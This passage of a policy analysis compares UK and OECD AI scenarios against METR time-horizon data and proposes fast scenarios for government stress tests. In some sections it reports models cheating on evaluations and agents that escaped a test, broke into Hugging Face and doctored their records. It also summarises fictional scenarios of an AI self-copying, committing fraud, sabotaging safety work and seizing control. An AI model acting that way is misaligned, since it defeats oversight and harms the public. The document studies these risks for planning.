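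All five scenarios describe the year 2030, with a few paragraphs on what might follow by 2040. GO-Science preferred to describe outcomes in a fixed year because a detailed account of each new model would soon go out of date. But the years before 2030 matter just as much to a ministry comparing its lead time with the time left. No development in the scenarios is dated before 2028, so a department opening a scheme in 2027 learns little about the conditions it will face at launch. Keeping the same end date also shortens the period that each new set covers. The first set looked about seven years ahead, and the second looks less than five.

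Finally, the scales are relative to today. A score of 1 or 5 marks the lowest or highest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI that is much better than in mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means that most people use it in some form. This keeps the scales useful as AI improves, but it means scores can't be compared between editions. For example, the bottom of the 2023 capability scale was AI that only responds to requests, but by 2026 agents were already doing hours of work on their own. Outsiders can also find the scales confusing. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) described them as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

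A more serious drawback is that the slowest scenario can only be as slow as the team thinks plausible. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress continues until 2028. No scenario has it stalling in 2027, for instance because investors lose patience. A finance ministry that wants to test its growth forecasts against a 2027 stall will have to write that scenario itself.

### Does better AI mean more AI?

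GO-Science acknowledges several other limits. The scenarios barely cover loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs. Shortages of energy and computing power might hold back AI use in far more futures than the set reflects. The faster scenarios depend heavily on expert judgement, because METR's time horizons can't support them alone. The scenarios in which AI spreads widely assume that it costs much less than a human worker. They also assume that the UK keeps its access to foreign models, so they wouldn't help a department prepare for losing that access overnight.

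For a fast scenario, the most important limitation is the assumption that higher capability brings higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. In the table, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption, and neither of the slow ones scores above 3. GO-Science concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access were restricted, or if laws, habits and organisations got in the way, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios describes this case, which is combination E in the miniature.

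Decent evidence supports taking E seriously. According to figures GO-Science collected, only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Driverless cars have spread much more slowly than their abilities have improved. But business adoption had more than doubled since late 2023, and ChatGPT's weekly users had been doubling every seven months, so AI use may not stay low for long.

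The assumption that adoption rises with capability is probably weakest in the fastest scenario. Firms need time to change contracts, retrain staff and satisfy their lawyers, and faster progress gives them less time to do this before the next system arrives. A sudden take-off could easily begin with several years in which AI can do most jobs but does few of them. GO-Science explains that this doesn't happen in its Take-Off scenario because military and economic rivalry push everyone to adopt AI quickly. The scenario needed an explanation because GO-Science's guide to how the uncertainties affect each other links insecure AI to low adoption, and Take-Off scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption. Legal liability and public hostility could similarly explain a scenario in which AI is powerful but few firms use it, and the Slow Burn scenario already relies on both.

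Ministries would need different plans for such a world. The labour ministry's retraining scheme would have few applicants, at least at first. But the officials who defend hospitals and power stations from cyberattack would not get extra time to prepare, because criminals can use a new model without waiting for a legal department to approve it.

### Did the experts drop the uncomfortable futures?

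A group of experts could drop a future that makes them uncomfortable, whether because it is frightening or because it doesn't fit the usual story. They could do this when they eliminate combinations or when they vote. Ritchey has noticed that when analysts work with scales, the pairs they rule out tend to combine the high end of one scale with the low end of another. Advanced AI with low adoption is such a pair. Elsewhere, Ritchey advises analysts to stay open to combinations that look "just plain weird" at first, since some of them turn out to be new ideas.

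Outsiders can't check what happened at either point in 2023, because GO-Science's account of the method leaves out the 13 shortlisted combinations, the reasons for rejecting the other 19, and the votes. But the scores of the winning scenarios suggest that the experts were willing to choose alarming ones. Two of the five scored 5 for capability. One of those two, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", scored 1 for safety and only 2 for use, so the experts had picked a version of the combination that is now missing.

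The first set had no cooperative future, since none of its scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation. The team had deliberately avoided favourable scenarios. When GO-Science had researchers show the scenarios to members of the public, the participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and experts may well too. The voters seem to have been more likely to leave out pleasant futures than frightening ones.

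In 2026, GO-Science merged its two scenarios with a capability of 5, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", because they overlapped. The merged scenario is called "Take-Off".

| | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
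| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two older scenarios shared a theme, AI that doesn't do what people want, but their scores were far apart. The differences on the five scales add up to 11 points, the second-widest gap among the ten pairs in the 2023 set. The merged scenario kept the restricted access and wide use of one and the poor safety of the other. It lost the world in which anyone can download extremely capable AI, most people barely use it, and misuse and accidents do serious damage. The merger made room for Augmented Growth, which corrected the gloominess of the first set, but the team could have kept both older scenarios and still added Augmented Growth by having six scenarios.

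Voting can also produce several similar scenarios, because people vote for individual scenarios, not for the set as a whole. Climate research offers some evidence on how well experts' scenarios cover the possibilities. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found that the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios were less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen and Talebian found that the scenario sets they assessed did fairly well, but they point out that adding scenarios to cover more futures can also add repetition.

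Software can choose the set instead. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) describe a program that takes the results of a morphological analysis and finds the small set of scenarios that differ most from each other. Researchers have used it for planning food supplies. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* proposes keeping only the most consistent combinations, then finding the smallest set of them that includes every level of every uncertainty.

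GO-Science's 2026 set does quite well by a loose version of that second rule. Each of the six scales has at least one scenario at 1 and another at 5, whereas the 2023 set had no scenario at the bottom of the scale for use or at the top for cooperation. But a set can include both ends of every scale and still miss an important combination of scores. The 2026 set has a scenario with a capability of 5 and another with an adoption of 1, but none with both.

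A ministry might do better to look for futures in which its own policy fails. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) selects scenarios partly on that basis and partly for variety. The method needs a policy to test, so it can't produce the common baseline that GO-Science wanted for the whole of government. A department could still start from the five shared scenarios and add one in which its own plans would work badly. For the labour ministry, that could be a world in which AI can replace most programmers by 2028 but employers take until 2033 to replace them.

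## How fast should the fastest scenario be?

GO-Science gives its Take-Off scenario a date, 2029, but no rate of progress that a ministry could compare with new measurements. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, does include rates. It describes four paths for AI progress and gives a simple rule for how METR's time horizon grows on each. These rules show that the fastest path was too slow. On the OECD's own starting figures, AI had overtaken it before the paper came out.

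### The OECD's four paths

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of late 2025. They can do tasks that take a person hours, but they make things up and people have to check their work. In "Progress Slows", the systems are useful assistants for clearly defined tasks of hours or days. In "Progress Continues", they complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, though they are still poor at learning as they go. In "Progress Accelerates", they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own, while robots mostly still lag behind human workers. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. Their evidence runs to October 2025, and neither they nor the experts they consulted thought it ruled out any of the four scenarios.

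The rules, which are in an annex, all start from the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the time horizon on software tasks. If progress continues, every doubling takes seven months. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the one before. If it stalls, the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

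On the accelerating path, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric sum:

*T* = 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1))

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last. That leaves 0.1*T* = 7(1 − 0.9^*n*), so

*T* = 7(1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

The same steps give 7(1.3^*n* − 1)/0.3 months for the slowing path. On the constant path, *T* is simply 7*n*.

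The OECD starts from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 385 times as long, or 8.6 doublings.

| Path | Months after August 2025 | AI finishes month-long projects four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 42 | early 2029 |
| Continues | 60 | August 2030 |
| Slows | 199 | early 2042 |
| Stalls | – | never |

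The OECD would put these dates later because it counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which assumes work around the clock. That adds about two doublings and moves the accelerating path to mid-2029 and the constant path to late 2031. A month of working hours is the better comparison because METR times people while they are working.

The annex also gives two figures for GPT-5's 50% time horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The table is right. METR's estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which somebody probably copied as 217. By coincidence, METR got 214 minutes when it re-estimated the time horizon in January 2026 on a larger set of tasks.

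### Why the accelerating path runs to infinity

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so *T* never exceeds 70 months however many doublings there are. On the accelerating path, infinitely many doublings therefore happen in less than six years, and the time horizon becomes infinite in June 2031.

Real AI progress can't follow the rule that far. After 50 doublings, the next one would take about a day, and no company could train, test and release a model in that time. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one. Task length also stops being a very meaningful measure once it exceeds a career. Hobbs and colleagues end their chart at one month because they assume the time horizon is no longer useful beyond that. The formula reasonably describes modest acceleration over the first eight or nine doublings, and June 2031 is only the date by which it must stop holding.

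The OECD also calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and shows how much its dates depend on it. By its estimates, the Progress Accelerates scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last. At 3% it could be 2034, and with no acceleration 2037. Worked backwards, these dates fit a target about 20 doublings above GPT-5, a task that would take one person more than 200 years. So the dates come from a part of the curve that the OECD itself considers unreliable. The month-long project is a safer milestone, and its dates are closer together: June 2027 at 30%, early 2029 at 10% and early 2030 at 3%.

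### How soon AI overtook it

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The table below compares these values with the accelerating path for the month each model came out. The lower end of each range starts from the OECD's figures for GPT-5. The upper end starts from METR's re-estimate of 214 minutes and assumes the 80% horizon rises in the same proportion, from 26 minutes to about 40.

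| | 50% horizon, measured | 50% horizon, accelerating path | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, accelerating path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h | 3.4–5.3 h | 66 min | 38–59 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 4.1–6.4 h | 70 min | 47–72 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h | 4.1–6.4 h | 90 min | 47–72 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 5.1–7.9 h | 186 min | 58–89 min |

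With the OECD's starting figures, GPT-5.2 was well above the path two months before the paper appeared. With the re-estimated start, it was only slightly above, and the first model clearly above the path was Opus 4.6, in February. The path doesn't reach the level of Mythos Preview until between November 2026 and early 2027, so that model came roughly seven to eleven months early.

The February lead was much smaller at 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 had two to three times the path's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was at most one and a half times the path's, and no higher than the path's on the re-estimated start. An employer who can't check every piece of work would care more about the 80% figure. By April the lead was almost the same at both reliability levels, with Mythos Preview's horizons two to three times the path's.

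These readings are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its lower end is only just above the path. The lower end for the 80% horizon is also only just above the path. GPT-5's interval runs from about two to eight hours, so the path might have started higher. Cheating also inflates the results on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

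METR treats any reading above 16 hours as unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder noted. METR described Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The lowest estimate is about where the accelerating path would have been that month, and the highest is at least 26 times the path's value.

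By November the best models had a horizon of about a work week, while the OECD's path stood at between 11 and 17 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations. This comparison is rougher because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks for those evaluations, as Newsroom America reported. Still, the OECD's path has been too slow on almost every reading since February, so it makes a poor upper limit even if any one of those readings is wrong.

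### The starting rate mattered more than the acceleration

The OECD's fast path failed mainly because it started too slowly. METR's January update gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert lists a more recent estimate of 129 days since 2023, with a range from 104 to 158. The accelerating path begins with a doubling time of seven months and wouldn't reach 131 days until November 2027.

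If the time horizon kept doubling at the recent rate of once every 129 days from GPT-5 onwards, without accelerating, AI would finish month-long projects four times in five by about September 2028, several months earlier than on the accelerating path. Growth so far seems to have been close to this rate. Going from GPT-5's re-estimated 214 minutes to a 40-hour week in November 2026 took about three and a half doublings in 15 months, or one every 4.3 months.

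Signs of the faster rate appeared before the OECD stopped collecting evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The OECD's annex lists doubling times for seven fields, and software had the second longest, after self-driving at 20 months. The horizon doubled every two and a half months for science questions and every four months for everyday computer use.

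Hobbs and colleagues had good reasons to use seven months for their middle path. The software data were the best available, the trend had lasted six years, and a change based on a few recent models could easily have been noise. Even Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably only somewhat faster than before. But a fast scenario should cover the possibility that a recent change is real, so Hobbs and colleagues should have started theirs from the recent rate, even if they thought the older one more likely.

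METR's doubling time is also more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 129 days per doubling, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the measured times would then understate how long those tasks are. The reanalysis had no data to test for this.

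Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. If the OECD's calculation is redone from there, the horizon has to double 5.75 times to reach a working month. The dates below are when AI would finish month-long projects 80% of the time.

| Doubling time at the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant | Each doubling 30% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (OECD) | December 2028 | August 2029 | February 2033 |
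| 129 days (METR, since 2023) | November 2027 | April 2028 | June 2030 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | May 2027 | September 2027 | February 2029 |

Even if progress now slows by the OECD's rule from a start of 129 days, AI would reach the month-long project two months earlier than on the OECD's constant path. A government that adopted the four paths in February 2026 and has not updated them would now have a central scenario slower than the current slow case.

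### When a fast path is too fast

Progress has fallen short of some fast scenarios. The original *AI 2027* forecast included an accelerating curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out, a forum user, tdko, argued that the model's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against that curve, and doubted that any model would reach eight times that length that year. tdko was right, as GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes in December. But four months later Mythos Preview reached more than seven times GPT-5's figure, so the evidence against a very fast path, though sound, was out of date within a year.

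A more serious objection is that the whole measure exaggerates what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google released on internal research tasks. At 80% success, METR's benchmark implied horizons for the same models that were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as the real ones at both companies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

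The benchmark figures in this comparison are estimates inferred from an index that combines many tests, but a gap of that size would matter a great deal to a labour ministry. It amounts to a little over five doublings, or nearly two years at 129 days each. If the gap stayed the same, AI would reliably do month-long research projects in early 2030 instead of April 2028. If the gap kept widening, it would happen later than that.

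Naam's data matter less for defence against cyberattack because they come from messy research, where people have to decide what to try and whether it worked. Breaking into a network is more like METR's tasks, which a program scores, because the attacker knows when it has worked. A cyber agency should probably plan around the benchmark date, while the labour ministry can treat that date as the earliest case and test a later one as well.

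Growth could also slow for physical reasons. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, but Hobbs and colleagues expected that growth to slow to about fourfold a year around 2026. Electricity supply may start to limit the largest training runs around 2030. The stalling and slowing paths therefore still deserve a test, but they need new starting points too. In the OECD's stalling scenario, the 80% horizon levels off at 52 minutes, which GPT-5.2 had already exceeded in December 2025. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% one, a stall that began today would leave employers with systems that can do about a day's work at 80% reliability, which is enough to change many junior jobs.

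### Choosing a date to test

A fast scenario has to be faster than the recent trend, which is now a doubling about every 129 days. The April 2028 date therefore now corresponds to the Progress Continues scenario. The fastest scenario should be based on the upper end of what current measurements and informed forecasts support.

The most relevant measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the increase to AI's part in the research. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most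 of what METR found most informative.

Suppose that the best 80% horizon in November 2026 was about eight hours, and that the 129-day doubling time shortens by METR's factor for every leading company. AI would then finish month-long projects 80% of the time by January 2028 if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, by August 2027 if it were twice as fast, and by May 2027 if it were three times as fast. This is a stretch, because METR's estimate concerns one company and uses a different index, and the published time horizons don't yet show a doubling of pace. But May 2027 is also the earliest date in the table above, which comes from an 89-day doubling time with 10% acceleration.

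Some forecasters expect AI to do far more than month-long projects by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Their view is near the fast end of expert opinion, which is the end that a fast scenario should be based on.

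A government could therefore reasonably test its plans against AI that can reliably complete month-long software projects in mid-2027, more than a year and a half earlier than in the OECD's accelerating path. If a superhuman AI researcher could plausibly exist in 2027, the government should also run at least one test in which the rest of Take-Off begins in 2027 or 2028 instead of 2029. The mid-2027 date for month-long projects doesn't prove 2029 wrong, because outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a much harder standard than finishing such a project.

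Companies also have better models than the public. In early 2026, according to Metavert, METR put the 80% horizon of the best public models at about an hour and a half, and that of the companies' internal models at probably three to four hours. At 129 days per doubling, that is a lead of four to six months. A scenario about what AI companies can do themselves should start that much earlier than one about what the public can buy.

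Moving the arrival date earlier eventually stops being useful. If it falls before any policy under consideration could be ready, they all fail and the ministry can't tell which is better. Suppose the ministry starts work on two retraining schemes in December 2026, one that takes a year to open and one that takes two. Both would be too late for a mid-2027 arrival, but only the second would be too late for April 2028. The ministry needs the later date to choose between the schemes, and the earlier one to find out what it could offer programmers within six months.

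## What must a fast scenario describe besides speed?

A ministry planning for AI that can reliably finish month-long projects by mid-2027 also needs to know who will have the systems and what they will do with them. The answers could differ even if AI's abilities grow equally fast. If anyone can download a system, hospitals will need protection from criminals within weeks. If two American companies keep theirs for their own use, a government may be unable to get one, or may not know the systems exist.

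A fast scenario therefore has to settle several things besides the date, each of which changes a decision.

| What the scenario settles | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| What makes progress speed up | Whether to monitor or limit the use of AI in AI research |
| How far companies' internal systems are ahead of public ones | Whether the government needs inspectors inside the companies |
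| Who can use the best systems | Whether to pay for computing power or guaranteed access |
| How quickly employers adopt them | When to open a retraining scheme |
| Whether the systems stay under control | Whether essential services can depend on them |
| How the US and China get on | Whether to plan around an international agreement |

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, which can then do more of the research. Chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can use improved software almost at once, so gains from software alone could feed back into research fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

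They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the uncertainty runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as a human expert and costs no more to run than today's systems.

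More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually quote the ratio *r* = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress speeds up.

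Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the exponents gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

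The answer is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 1, the same nine doublings would take about 40 months. At 0.73, the bottom of the 90% range for one of the three areas, they would take about eight years, assuming β stays the same. The central estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly and may count some of the effects of that growth as software progress. But most of them leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training.

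### What could make the loop fizzle

Computing power is probably the most important unknown. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a feedback loop that improves only software adds none. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

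AI may also be unable to do some research tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research gets at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research because of the tasks AI can't do. But efficiency is also more likely to be the bottleneck, since it had lower returns than capability in 80% of the paper's random draws.

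Progress may also be uneven because some tasks are harder to verify than others. Much of AI research offers the same quick, checkable feedback as mathematics and programming, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore speed up AI research while improving much more slowly at medicine or management, so a health ministry shouldn't assume that every ability will arrive together.

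Finally, each trip around the loop takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that if this time is fixed, AI's abilities can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is, though they can still grow faster than exponentially. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, companies would have to keep improving existing models between runs or get several doublings from each new model. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems.

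Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion could begin soon, though AI hasn't yet sped up research enough to start one. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer or limit it, and prepare for the effects.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, was more cautious in August 2026. It found good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. Full automation might only keep the current trend going. IFP still recommends 23 preparatory measures, chosen partly because they would be useful even if the danger never appears. It also proposes agreeing in advance on which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that did such research would then have incentives to move staff and computing power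 to safety research or to spreading existing AI.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so a government has no good reason to choose between these views. It needs one scenario in which the feedback loop makes progress faster and faster, and another in which automation only sustains the existing trend.

### Who sees the best systems, and who can use them

Companies' internal AI systems are months ahead of the ones they sell. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Governments may therefore learn of an advance only when it goes on sale.

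The delay between building a model and releasing it matters more when progress is fast. In *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, a fictional company called FrontierAI keeps its latest model for internal use. It later releases a system that it describes as AGI, which is already five months out of date. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, a system five months ahead can handle tasks a little over twice as long. If progress were three times as fast, it could handle tasks about 12 times as long.

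Countries without a leading laboratory also have to worry about access to AI. In one CFG ending, "Silicon blackmail", American companies hint that they will leave Europe unless it relaxes its rules, and then begin suspending their services. Access is too easy in another ending, "Decentralised mayhem", where researchers remove the safeguards from a powerful free model and criminals use it to attack shops and local governments. A country might prepare for the first by paying for its own data centres and models, or for the second by spending the money on cyber defence, but neither investment would help much in the other scenario.

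### Adoption, control and rivalry

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the development of an AI ability, its adoption, and the resulting changes in society. Experts disagree about the speed of each stage, so a fast scenario needs a separate assumption about adoption.

A fast scenario should specify whether AI systems stay under control, because this affects how far a government can rely on them for its own response. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests found a way to communicate. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. If a hospital's defences depend on a similar system, the cyber agency needs a way to switch it off and keep the hospital running.

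Relations between the US and China affect both the danger and the help available. In CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI system copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 through fraud and theft before the authorities shut it down. The scare leads governments to fund joint safety research. In its "Arms race" scenario, China steals American models, and later proposals for a pause fail because neither side can verify that the other has stopped. A government could plan to enforce shared safety standards in "Diplomacy", but in "Arms race" it would need to prepare for attacks on data centres and a cut in the supply of chips.

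### Five scenarios or one story

CFG builds its five scenarios around whether automated research makes AI's abilities grow quickly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario splits into two endings.

| CFG scenario | Main story | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress runs short of data and investment | Useful AI spreads gradually, or a sudden advance leads to a wave of cyberattacks |
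| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents that still need supervision | Europe builds a competitor, or the companies use their power against it |
| Diplomacy | An escaped AI system brings governments together | Countries license safe AI, or a partial pause begins to fail |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects | War over Taiwan, or an uneasy truce with inspections |
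| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | Prosperity with people mostly sidelined, or AI seizes control |

CFG's scenarios are more useful for testing plans against fast progress than against concentrated AI development. CFG defines centralised development as having a single dominant actor, but at least two developers remain in the race in every main story. A government worried about a true monopoly would have to add a scenario for it.

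*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a single future in much more detail. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to make its software research 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. China steals the company's model, which tightens the race. Within about a year, AI goes from automating most coding to far surpassing people at every cognitive task. When researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety work, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a pause of a few months is just enough to make the American systems safe.

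Writing a single story is a good way to expose gaps in a causal argument, because the writers have to explain how each event leads to the next. AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team tried for a while to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't find realistic international politics that would allow a longer pause. This suggests that a government hoping for a longer pause would need to prepare an international agreement well before the emergency.

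A branching set of stories is better for testing a policy than a single story. Mengesha and colleagues found that needs varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes, so one cyberattack story, however detailed, would miss much of that variation. CFG's stories also share some early events and then split, so an official can see which event made the difference. In Plateau, the outcome depends on whether one enormous training run succeeds in 2027.

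A scenario used as a stress test needs a plausible cause of failure, but its sequence of events doesn't have to be likely. The usual objection to *AI 2027*, that a chain of unlikely events is extremely unlikely, is therefore a problem for it as a forecast but not as a stress test. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, the critic Gary Marcus gave each of eight necessary conditions a 5% chance and multiplied them, which gives odds of about one in 26 billion. The multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent, and many of them aren't. If the first had a 5% chance and each of the others an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the result would be about 1%. Any detailed account of the future will also get details wrong, and Lifland gave the specific goals that the story assigns to its AI only a 10 or 20% chance.

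Lifland says that readers focused on the year in the story's title more than the team had expected, and that he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios followed. Moving the events to 2028 or halving their speed would have required so much rewriting that the team made few changes even as its forecasts shifted. A government that relies on one story may also keep an old date because changing it is too much work.

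CFG's set has a different weakness, because the writers' choices can decide the answer. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. It then discarded many of the 512 possible combinations, including those in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, even though it didn't think these unlikely. CFG argues that misuse matters more to policymakers and that the set had to stay manageable. That is reasonable for planning cyber defences, but an official deciding whether to ban such models would find large-scale misuse in every scenario that includes them, and would learn little about the downsides of a ban.

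The set is also becoming dated, since CFG finished it in April 2025. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, its gradual scenarios assumed steps of about 0.05 to 0.1 from a score of 0.75 in 2024, while Take-off assumed 1.21 by the end of 2025. The best systems reached 1.13. In Plateau, progress levels off in 2026, which didn't happen, so a slow scenario now has to start from much better AI.

### Combinations that the published sets leave thin

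None of the UK scenarios combines fast capability progress with slow adoption, and the combination barely appears in the others. CFG left the speed of adoption out of its nine core factors because it expected adoption to follow from AI's abilities, competition and safety. In its Take-off scenario, businesses adopt AI faster than any earlier technology. Chan and colleagues take slow adoption more seriously, since experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay the effects of even superhuman AI.

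Scenarios that combine fast progress with good security are rare too. CFG also left companies' protection against theft out of its core factors. In *AI 2027*, the American developer loses its model to China, and even in the happier ending it isn't sure its safety measures have worked. An official deciding how much to spend on protecting AI companies can't learn from these stories what would happen if the protection worked. Good security would probably keep powerful models from criminals, but it could also make them harder for allied governments to obtain.

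Published scenarios give little attention to a long plateau followed by a jump. In CFG's version, rapid progress resumes after about a year. A plateau of four or five years would damage a government's preparations more, because ministers would cut budgets and specialists would find other jobs. When progress resumed, nobody would be left to carry out whatever plans still existed.

### A minimum set

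Six scenarios could cover these gaps and still be manageable. The four fast ones should share a single capability curve, in which AI reliably finishes month-long projects in mid-2027 and then takes over AI research. As with the paired scenarios in the UK set, if a policy fails in only some of these four, speed can't be the reason.

| | AI's abilities | Who can use the best systems | Adoption | Control | US–China relations |
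|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Stop improving in 2027 | Anyone, after a few months | Gradual | Mostly holds | Tense |
| Trend | Keep growing at the recent rate | Anyone, after a few months | Gradual | Mostly holds | Tense |
| Fast and open | Grow much faster | Anyone, after a few months | Fast | Mostly holds | Tense |
| Fast but unused | Grow much faster | Anyone, after a few months | Slow | Mostly holds | Tense |
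| Fast and locked away | Grow much faster | Two governments and their chosen companies | Slow elsewhere | Holds | Hostile |
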